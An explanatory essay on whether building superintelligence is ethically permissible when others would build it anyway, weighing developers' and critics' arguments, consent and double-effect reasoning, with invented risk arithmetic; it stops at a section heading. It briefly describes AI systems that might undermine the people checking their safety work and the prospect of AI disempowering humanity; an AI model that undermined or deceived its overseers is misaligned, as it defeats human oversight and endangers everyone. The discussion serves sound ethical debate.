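# Whether building superintelligence is ethically permissible when others will build it anyway

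## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders and staff say it could kill or disempower everyone. A common defence of continuing is that someone else would build it if they did not. The dispute over this defence draws on old questions in moral philosophy about whether a good end can justify a dangerous means, and whether a wrong act is still wrong if someone else would otherwise do it.

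In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, why he was about to start work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where he thought he might do the most good. Yet he gave superintelligence a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He did not think the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI currently justify any developer running that risk. He thought this was likely true even for a selfish person who cares only about the near term, since a delay of a few years to understand safety better would probably serve that person too. In his view, the only viable justifications left appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop superintelligence instead.

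Carlsmith held that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He thought the solution in principle is coordination and enforcement, so that nobody builds superintelligence until the science of safety is radically better. The hard question for him was how to act while no such restraint exists. He did not think his views implied that Anthropic should shut down alone, though he thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race.

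By the end of 2026 several frontier developers (companies training AI systems at or near the limit of current capability) had made similar progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the American ones as "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. On November 30 he said that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and he asked for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how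 much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say what the first limit should be or who would check it. A week earlier Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than people (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). None of these statements committed a company to stop building more capable AI.

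### The argument in four premises

The "others will build it" argument needs four premises when spelled out for a developer deciding whether to continue building superintelligence.

1. Someone will build superintelligence. (Empirical.)
2. If we abstained, that would not prevent it or delay it by much. (Empirical.)
3. If we build it, the outcome will be no worse than if we leave it to the others, and may be better. (Empirical, once people agree on which outcomes are worse.)
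4. An act that makes things no worse is permissible. (Moral.)

From these it follows that we may build it.

Premise 1 gives the argument less support than it seems to. "Someone will build it" could be true only because the speaker is about to build it, and then it is no defence. The argument needs a claim about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, and premise 2 supplies that. Suppose a man waters his neighbour's plants while she is away, and a second neighbour with a key would have done it if he hadn't. The plants would have lived either way, so his watering made no difference to their survival, even though it kept them alive.

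Some people inside the industry reject premise 1. Wang called the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable a "particular form of lazy thinking", and repeated that "this path is not inevitable" in a follow-up reported in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar point to Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca. He said the developers are scared of what they are building and would like something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anything can. He thinks they are mistaken, because the race could not continue at anything like its present pace without huge supplies of chips and energy. If he is right, premise 1 holds partly because developers believe it and expect one another to keep building.

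A little arithmetic shows how the empirical premises lean on one another. Let *q* be the probability that others build superintelligence if our developer abstains, and *r* the probability of catastrophe if they do so without it. Let *s* be the probability of catastrophe if our developer joins in, whoever finishes first, and assume that in this case someone does finish. Abstaining then carries a risk of *q* × *r*, and joining in carries a risk of *s*. Leaving aside the benefits of the technology and the value of any delay, building makes things no worse only if

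*s* ≤ *q* × *r*.

If the others are certain to succeed (*q* = 1), the developer only has to avoid raising the risk, but if they might fail, the developer has to lower it. With invented figures of *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.25, abstaining carries a 20% risk (0.8 × 0.25), so the developer must reduce the risk from 25% to 20% just to match that. At *q* = 0.5, the developer must halve the risk to 12.5%. Doubt about premises 1 and 2 therefore raises the standard of safety required for premise 3.

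The inequality also sets no upper limit on the risk a developer may accept. With *q* = 1, *r* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.89, the argument permits the developer to take part in a project with an 89% chance of catastrophe because the alternative has a 90% chance. Some readers will take that as a refutation of premise 4, and others as a correct, if grim, result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attack premise 3, arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they don't think any team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. On that view, *r* and *s* are both close to 1. This removes the hope that a careful developer would make the outcome better, but it leaves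 "no worse" nearly intact, because if everyone dies whoever builds it, one more builder does harm only by bringing the date forward or making it more likely that anyone succeeds.

### "It makes no difference" and "better us than them"

The argument has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is only that taking part makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch it in *Making Sense of the Death Race* (from *If Anyone Builds It*), where an engineer thinks that superintelligence will probably kill everyone but that the engineer's own actions change nothing. Even if the engineer's actions do change nothing, that only removes an objection to taking the job. The reason to take it has to come from somewhere else, such as the salary or the interest of the work.

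The strong version of the argument gives a reason to build superintelligence, which is that it is better for us to build it than for others to. Amodei is its most prominent advocate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that holding back would either deprive people of the benefits of AI or leave it to authoritarian states, though he also called it reckless to go too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described the idea behind Anthropic as making the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Instead, he thinks Anthropic can reduce risk through example and competition, as other companies copy safety practices that attract staff and customers.

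The two versions are hard to combine, because "it makes no difference" assumes the developer is insignificant, while "better us than them" assumes it has influence. A company influential enough to raise its rivals' standards can probably also make them move faster. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that leading the field gives a company more power to pull others upward but also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's racing leads others to race to superintelligence too, which is a bad trade if the safety standard at the "top" is still woefully inadequate. A defender can reply that the good influence outweighs the bad. That may be true, but it depends on the relative size of the two effects, which can't be established just by observing that others are building.

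Amodei's position also rests on more than what others will do. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his reasons include the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Carlsmith thinks that the benefits do not justify the present risk and that no actor has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. They could therefore agree about what every rival will do and still disagree about whether anything else could justify continuing.

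The argument can also be made in bad faith. Carlsmith's example of a bad justification is that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action". Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a cynic who reasons that developers might as well get rich before they die. Krueger's list for the parliamentarians of why companies carry on included "If we don't do it, somebody else will", the desire for a great deal of money and, for some people, a wish to usher in a new species. One person can have several of these motives, and a bad one does not make the premises false, since a greedy developer may still be right that its rivals would succeed without it. But motive does bear on how far to trust a developer's own estimate of *s*. One rough test of good faith is whether the speaker would stop if the premises failed, for example if every rival agreed to stop under inspection, because someone who would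 carry on anyway was relying on another reason.

### Outcomes, constraints and excuses

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of the value of its outcomes. If a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch and on her way meets a stranger who needs a lift to hospital, a consequentialist would compare the outcomes of each choice. The promise would count only through its effects, such as her friend's disappointment if she broke it.

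Premise 4 sounds like consequentialism, but it is laxer than the usual form, which requires the best available outcome, not just one no worse than doing nothing. A developer that abstains still has staff, money and a public voice. Carlsmith mentions that Anthropic could use these to leave the race and turn entirely to advocacy, or to do safety research and publish it. If either would do more good than building, then building is wrong under the usual form of consequentialism, even if it makes things no worse than simply shutting down would.

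A moral constraint is a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome. Most people think it is wrong to take twenty pounds from a colleague's coat and give it to a food bank, even though the money would do more good there. Someone who accepts moral constraints will ask whether building superintelligence is a forbidden kind of act, perhaps because it exposes people to a grave risk of death without their agreement. If it is, premise 4 fails even if the outcome is no worse.

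The strong version can still appeal to a lesser-evil justification, the claim that a normally wrong act is permitted because it prevents a much greater harm. For example, a passer-by may smash a stranger's car window to free a baby on a hot day. This justification requires a large difference in outcomes, and the one-point improvement in the example above is hardly large. Carlsmith, discussing jobs at harmful institutions, writes that even if taking such a job does good on balance, it is a further question whether it is "deontologically permissible", that is, whether a moral constraint forbids it.

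A permissible act is one a person may do or not do, like spending a free Saturday at the beach. An act is required if not doing it would be wrong. If the same person sees a child struggling in the water, calling the lifeguard is required. An excused act is wrong, but the person who did it deserves less blame than usual or none. If a hospital keeps a nurse on for a second shift and she misreads a label and gives the wrong dose, she ought not to have given it, but few people would blame her much.

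Defenders of AI development sometimes shift between these verdicts. "Better us than them" might show that building is permissible or even required, if the gain is large enough. "The competition leaves us no choice" sounds more like an excuse, and anyone who offers an excuse concedes that the act is wrong. Outsiders still have every reason to prevent an excused act, just as the nurse's exhaustion is a reason to change the rota.

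### Who is deciding

The "we" in the premises can mean a company, an employee, an investor or a state, and a premise that is true for one may be false for another.

If a company decides not to train the next system and its rivals are a few months behind, the system arrives roughly that much later, plus any effect the company's example has on the rivals. The Business Times quotes Amodei calling even a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. This measures what the company gives up, but not how much safety anyone gains from the six weeks.

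Premise 2 is easier to believe for most employees, because a large company can usually replace one engineer. But an employee also has choices that the company lacks, such as working only on safety, or leaving and speaking out. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, but he says this doesn't settle whether he should work there, provided that his own work does good. Jacob Coxon left after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. When he resigned, he said that neither company was acting responsibly (Sharma and Monalisa, *The Indian Express*). *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes".

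An investor supplies capital or buys a share of the returns. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what The Business Times calls the biggest initial offering in history. People who buy newly issued shares in such an offering help fund the company, while people who later buy existing shares on the exchange pay another shareholder. In both cases someone else would probably have bought the shares, so investors can easily use the weak version of the argument. The strong version is harder for them to use because owning a few shares doesn't make any model safer, though a holding large enough to carry significant voting power might.

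The argument changes most when a state makes it, usually in the form "if we don't do it, China will". Common Dreams reports on critics who reply that this reasoning risks a contest like the nuclear arms race and that China worries about extinction too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) grants that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would achieve and why Americans should assume that they would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. Unlike a company, a government can also act on premise 1 directly. It can forbid development within its borders, which is the aim of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It can also restrict chip sales abroad and negotiate with the rival whose conduct it is predicting.

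## The case for building it because others will

### From Altman's email to Anthropic's "calculated bet"

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was "going to happen anyway", it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-style pay if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and in December they launched OpenAI. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

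Google had bought DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, the year before. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk's lawyers say that he had tried to stop the sale, and that in March 2015 he and Altman began drafting an open letter asking the US government to regulate AI. They quote the email without the word "anyway", which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They accuse Altman of feigning altruism to get Musk's money. The lawsuit did not settle whether Altman was sincere, because a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

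Altman gave no reason in his first email to think that someone other than Google would do better, but he did in his June follow-up. He wanted to create the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment", and make safety "a first-class requirement". He described individual empowerment as the distributed version of the future and said it seemed safest. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. His co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a 2016 draft answer for *Wired* that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep a bad one in check.

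OpenAI's founders worried about one company controlling AI, and part of their remedy was to distribute it widely. That helps only if spreading powerful AI is less dangerous than concentrating it. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Sharing the benefits depends much more on OpenAI's own good behaviour than does having many developers who can check one another.

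By the time Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, OpenAI had become one of the "others" building AI. Amodei recalls that the risks of AI had left him with the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He concluded that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". If he is right, and if many companies can build powerful AI, it matters a lot which of them do it and how.

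Anthropic's most direct statement of the argument is in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants its models to have. Anthropic writes that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and that developing it anyway is "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to people who care less about safety. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Amodei seems to have little doubt that it holds, since in the same month he called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

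Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that Anthropic takes "full responsibility for our actions regardless". Anthropic is therefore claiming that taking part is the right choice in a bad situation, rather than asking people to excuse a wrong that competition forced on it. To support that claim, it needs reasons to think its participation makes things better.

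### Amodei's reasons for not stopping

Amodei's reasons for continuing mostly concern AI development as a whole, and they are weaker when applied to one company.

Amodei worries most about authoritarian states. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises his January 2026 essay as urging democracies to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* imagined a country with 100 million AI geniuses in its data centres, 10 million of whom might work on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons research. He thought a nation even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In September he called for a slower pace, provided that China did not overtake the United States and its allies (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps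 to pace AI development*).

If he is right about all of this, some democratic country should keep developing AI, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Meta would continue, and because the American developers are only months apart, most of the American lead would remain. The threat from China therefore gives Anthropic a reason to continue only to the extent that its departure would shrink that lead.

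The benefits of AI raise a similar problem. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, more people would die if AI were delayed. But if Anthropic's rivals would build the same technology within months, they would also deliver most of the same cures. A company that discounts the harm it does because others would have done it anyway must discount the good it does in the same way.

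The remaining claim is that Anthropic changes how the rest of the industry behaves, or that it would build superintelligence better than other developers would. This claim does apply to a single company, and the other arguments can't replace it.

### How a careful developer might improve the outcome

The most obvious way for a careful developer to reduce the risk is to finish first with safer methods. Amodei says this is not his aim, but many people have it in mind when they say "better us than them". For this to work, the developer must be ahead, know how to make superintelligence appreciably safer, and be able to do the extra work without losing its lead. Even then, if a reckless rival can build its own superintelligence six months later, the world still faces the risk from that system unless the first one helps prevent it. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending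 against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But a company that could hold off every rival would have enormous power, and he also worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

A careful developer that never finishes first might still help through its research. Anthropic says that commercial success lets it do research on frontier models. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were poor subjects for research on alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) because they could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares slowing down to study them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

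For this to justify building frontier models, safety researchers must need the models and have no other adequate way to access them. Whoever builds superintelligence first must also learn of their findings in time and be willing to use them. The first condition is less certain to hold than it used to be, because Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', partly so that they can help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. If other frontier developers did the same, scientists studying dangerous models might not need a safety-focused company to build more of them. Their access would still depend on the developers' consent unless governments required it.

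Safety practices can also spread through competition for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is his own recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. The effect on safety also depends on whether rivals copy the substance of a practice and not just its appearance, and whether the practice is good enough to matter when systems become really dangerous. thezvi thinks the effects are usually good, but that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about how much it helps recruiting.

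A more recent example, and one that is easier to check, is Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps across the industry. This is what one would expect if Anthropic's example influenced others, but it isn't proof, because Altman said that OpenAI had already been discussing the need to slow the frontier for weeks (The Indian Express). Amodei also says in a footnote that a company can push its rivals toward better practices without being in the lead, although less powerfully. So even if setting an example works well, it gives Anthropic only a limited reason to push the frontier forward.

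Another argument for building is that it lets a developer give credible warnings. A frontier developer may see a danger before outsiders do, and governments may believe it because it is speaking against its commercial interest. Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says revealed real risks to cybersecurity and proved that AI models now matter to national strategy. He thinks policymakers have since become unusually open to action. Warnings justify building only if officials act on them and the months of notice are worth more than the danger created by getting the evidence. Anthropic was able to warn about Mythos Preview because it had built the model, though a defender of building would say that a rival would soon have built something similar and might have said less about it.

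Listeners don't always take the warnings at face value. Amodei says people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to bend regulation to its own advantage. Such accusations are easy to make against a company that warns of catastrophe while selling the product. Carlsmith, who is more worried about misalignment than he believes most of Anthropic is, thinks the company's position in the industry may make its technical views unusually credible, and that it should therefore choose carefully when to warn of danger.

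Altman linked building AI to regulating it as early as June 2015, when he suggested holding back the open letter on regulation until the new lab was under way because he suspected more people would support it then. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The company has since proposed compulsory third-party testing, with government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. He compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aeroplanes.

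This influence counts in favour of building only if the laws end up stronger than they would have been without the company, and if the company still wants them when they become expensive. In his first email, Altman promised to "aggressively support all regulation". Ten years later, in the *Second Amended Complaint*, Musk's lawyers, who had every reason to put it harshly, accused OpenAI of killing SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI. But Amodei also says he had mixed feelings about the bill, because he feared that laws written too early would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important risks. He may have been right, but it still means that a safety-focused developer will sometimes use its influence against a stricter law, and critics will have to decide whether to trust its reasons.

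### Carlsmith's comparison

Carlsmith feels worse about the current AI landscape without Anthropic than with it. He thinks frontier companies are well placed to do certain valuable things and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. His examples include sharing alignment research and demonstrations of alarming model behaviour, supporting the right regulations and pauses, and using large numbers of AI systems for safety research at the right time. He expects these benefits to outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up AI and intensifying the race. But he says he is less sure than he'd like to be that the company is good on balance.

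Carlsmith also gives reasons to distrust the comparison with a world without Anthropic. Many safety-minded researchers now work at the company, and if it didn't exist, some of them would be at non-profits, in government or at rival developers. Imagining that they would disappear along with the company makes Anthropic look more valuable than it is. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. That matters for the mechanisms above, because a warning is most valuable when the company would lose most by giving it.

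His verdict is favourable only by comparison. He has spent much of a year working out the most promising plan he knows for making superintelligence safe, and he describes it as getting lucky or getting the AIs to solve the problem for us. Luck would mean the safety problem doesn't need major scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to rely on AI systems short of superintelligence to make those advances very quickly. They would struggle to check the systems' work, the systems might be undermining them, and they couldn't learn from failures that kill everyone. He thinks every company on track to build superintelligence is heading for this kind of bet or a worse one. He therefore believes there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important role in it.

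He joined partly because he doesn't think restraint is enough by itself. Time gained by slowing AI development is most useful if people spend it learning how to make AI safe, and he thinks some of that work goes better inside a frontier company. He also expects some of what a good company does, such as sharing evidence of danger, to make restraint more likely. But he wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice, and he doesn't specify when it would be. After joining, he wrote significant parts of Claude's constitution, so where his views match the company's in that document, the agreement isn't independent support for either.

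### How much acceleration would cancel the benefit

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the race. The numbers are invented. Suppose that without a new, careful developer, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If the newcomer enters, it has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, and its system would carry a 15% risk. In the other 70% of cases someone else gets there first, and the risk is 20% plus *d* percentage points, where *d* is the risk added by a faster race. The total risk with the newcomer is

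0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × (20% + *d*) = 18.5% + 0.7 × *d*.

This is below 20% only if *d* is less than about 2.1 percentage points (1.5 ÷ 0.7). So entering the race raises the overall risk if it adds 2.5 points to the risk from everyone else, even though the newcomer's own system is five points safer than its rivals' would be.

The limit depends heavily on the newcomer's chance of winning. If that chance is 10% instead of 30%, *d* has to be below about 0.6 points, and if it is 50%, *d* can be as high as 5. The example also favors the newcomer, because it assumes that the faster race makes only the newcomer's rivals less careful. If the race adds *d* points to the newcomer's risk as well, the limit falls from 2.1 points to 1.5. If there is only a 90% chance that anyone would build superintelligence without the newcomer, the starting risk is 18% instead of 20%. Entry then raises the total risk even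 when *d* is zero, assuming that someone is certain to succeed once the newcomer has joined.

But the newcomer may also make its rivals safer through research, example and regulation, which would reduce *d*, possibly below zero. With these numbers, cutting the rivals' risk by one point lowers the total by 0.7 points, while cutting the newcomer's own risk by one point lowers it by 0.3. A company that will probably not finish first should therefore care more about its effect on its rivals' safety than about the safety of its own system. This fits Amodei's emphasis on improving the whole industry.

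Nobody has a good estimate of *d*. Competition for researchers began as soon as OpenAI launched in 2015. Altman heard that day that DeepMind was planning massive counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). The emails show a newcomer provoking its rival, but not how much sooner superintelligence will arrive as a result.

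Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If so, a developer whose presence shortens that period by a year or two could do great damage. He might reply that acceleration before 2026 did little harm, because the models were too weak to learn much from, provided that the industry slows down now. The case for having entered the race would then depend partly on a slowdown that Anthropic can't bring about alone.

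Suppose the newcomer does fairly well and *d* is 1 point. The total risk then falls from 20% to 19.2%. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the reduction saves about 64 million lives in expectation, out of eight billion, and a consequentialist could reasonably call it one of the best things any company has ever done. The newcomer also now has a 4.5% chance (0.3 × 15%) of building the system that kills everyone, up from zero.

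## The case that good ends do not justify building it

A consequentialist will care that the newcomer in that example lowers the total risk. People who say that good ends do not justify wrongful means will care that the newcomer itself takes on a 4.5% chance of killing everyone. But they have to explain why the means are wrongful, because training a computer program is not obviously wrong in the way murder or theft is.

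### What the wrong is supposed to be

Some complaints about AI companies, such as that they mislead the public or use other people's writing without paying, don't count against superintelligence itself, because a company could stop doing these things and keep building. Klotz (2026) makes a deeper complaint in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, arguing that anyone who creates a new kind of intelligent being is responsible for the conditions it needs to flourish. He also argues that developers have a duty of caution, because general intelligence may not even be good for the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without it, while humans have lasted about 300,000 and already face dangers of their own making. This is thin evidence about machines, and Klotz does not conclude that AI research should stop.

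The complaint that would count against the whole project is that it exposes everyone to a risk of death without their agreement. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Building superintelligence now would expose everyone alive to a serious risk of death.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, even for a good purpose.
3. Most people have not consented.

So building superintelligence now is wrong even if everyone survives, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone.

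Some support for premise 1 comes from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also says Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* (2026).

On premise 3, Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that, as far as he and Soares know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance at a cure, and nobody has asked the families either. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, which even he finds a bit much.

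A majority's consent isn't the same as each person's consent, though. If 70% of people voted to go ahead, the other 2.4 billion would face a risk they hadn't accepted. Häggström's standard is democratic legitimacy. Majorities do impose some risks on minorities, for example by building airports, but it is much less clear that they may impose a 10% risk of death. A critic who relies on consent therefore has to choose between requiring unanimity, which would also rule out most airports, and accepting a vote, which leaves premise 2 unsatisfied for everyone outvoted.

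thezvi puts the accusation most bluntly, in a section title that calls building a thing that might kill everyone "Deontologically Evil". He says he is not a deontologist, meaning someone who believes in moral constraints, and he accepts that a person might have reason to do it anyway after weighing the costs and benefits. What he objects to is pretending that it isn't evil. He also rejects the defence that someone else would do it. So his position is that building needs a very good reason, which is weaker than saying that no reason could ever be good enough.

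### Doing evil so that good may come

The principle behind the accusation is old. In Romans 3:8, Paul rejects as slander the charge that he teaches people to do evil so that good may come. The Catechism of the Catholic Church teaches that a good intention can't make an act good if the act is wrong in itself, and gives lying as an example. But neither text settles whether building superintelligence is evil, so someone who thinks it isn't can still accept the principle.

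In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that we must treat people as ends, with lives of their own to run, and never merely as means. The first half of this principle fits superintelligence better than the second. A man who borrows money with a promise he knows he won't keep uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender couldn't agree to what he is really doing. The developer of a superintelligence isn't using the eight billion people it puts at risk, because the project doesn't need them, except as customers. But a developer who risks their lives without asking has arguably failed to treat them as ends, though this objection again depends on consent.

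Catholic moral theology also has a doctrine for acts with both good and bad effects. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and in its usual form it permits such an act if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the agent achieves the good one.
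4. The good effect is important enough, in proportion to the bad one, to justify causing it.

Many versions also require that there be no less harmful way to achieve the good. Aquinas thought it wrong to use more force in self-defence than one needs. In the standard example, a pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing that the explosion will kill some people who live nearby. He may be justified if the factory matters enough to the war. A pilot who bombs the same people's homes to terrify their government into surrendering fails the third condition, because their deaths are his means of forcing the surrender.

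An AI developer is more like the first pilot. It doesn't intend human extinction, and extinction would do nothing to cure cancer or keep a dictator from getting AI first. Critics can't show that the act fails the first condition just by describing it as putting everyone at risk. If they could always count a foreseen bad effect as part of the act, nothing with a bad effect would ever pass, and the doctrine would be useless. The case therefore depends on whether the good is in proportion to the risk and whether there is a safer way to get it.

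Yudkowsky answers the second question by arguing that people don't have to choose between taking the gamble now and never having the benefits. They can work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, use narrow AI to speed up medical research, and take the time to build superintelligence properly. He also suggests that dying people could have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them, which is a long shot, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. The other alternatives are reasonable if the goal is to cure disease, although they would probably be slower.

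Other ways of developing a cancer vaccine are not alternatives to building superintelligence if the goal is to prevent a more reckless company from building it first, because a vaccine doesn't slow down a rival. The alternatives for that purpose include safety research, advocacy and treaties. A developer who relies on the doctrine of double effect would have to show that these are unavailable or would work less well.

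### Why driving is allowed

A rule against risking other people's lives can forbid too much. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we might run somebody over when we drive to work, or give somebody the flu by talking to them. If it were wrong to take any risk of killing someone, almost everything we do would be wrong. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Decker thinks it defeats the deontological case against AI, because once people argue about which risks are too large, they have already accepted consequentialism.

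This last step is a mistake. A speed limit sets a numerical threshold, but a driver caught doing 90 in a 30 zone can't get off by proving that the time he saved was worth more than the danger he caused. Similarly, the size of a risk can determine whether a moral constraint applies, and once it does, ordinary benefits are not enough to justify breaking it.

Decker is right that a defender of the constraint has to say roughly how much risk is too much. One proposal is a fixed limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of killing any particular person. This would permit an ordinary drive to work. But it ignores the number of people at risk, since a project that gave everyone on Earth a one-in-a-million risk would kill about 8,000 people on average. A developer could also evade the limit by splitting a dangerous project into a thousand small steps, each below it, so the limit would have to apply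 to the whole project.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that we may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another to about the same degree, and even people who don't drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Building superintelligence looks much less fair, since a few thousand people are endangering billions who do nothing comparable to them. But the few thousand would die too, and if the technology works, nearly everyone might gain. If the gamble is a good one for each person, Hansson's test might permit it.

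Another option is to scale the constraint to the probability of death. Suppose that killing one person is justified only if it saves at least 100 others (the figure is invented). A drive with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone would then need a benefit worth a hundred-thousandth of a life, and getting to work might be worth that much. If building superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected deaths would be 80 million. To justify that, the developer would have to save 100 times as many people, which is everyone alive. Above 1%, even saving everyone wouldn't be enough, unless future generations or much longer lives also counted.

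Some people will think it misleading to compare expected deaths with deaths in an actual war, because expected deaths are an average and a 1% risk also means a 99% chance that nobody dies. Even so, under either the fixed or the proportional limit, driving is permissible and a 10% risk of killing everyone is far too high. A developer who accepts an estimate like Hubinger's therefore can't do much to defend building superintelligence by arguing that the exact limit is hard to set. That difficulty matters more for a developer who thinks the risk is 0.01%, though even that risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

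The proportional version also helps answer the question of who else is breaking the rule. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes telling companies to stop unilaterally, compared working at an AI company to using its products. The comparison appalled thezvi, because one customer has only a marginal economic effect, while an employee is actively working on the thing that might kill everyone. If the constraint depends on how much a person adds to the risk, a customer who pays for a chatbot needs very little justification, but a researcher who makes the next model possible needs a lot.

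### When a greater harm overrides the constraint

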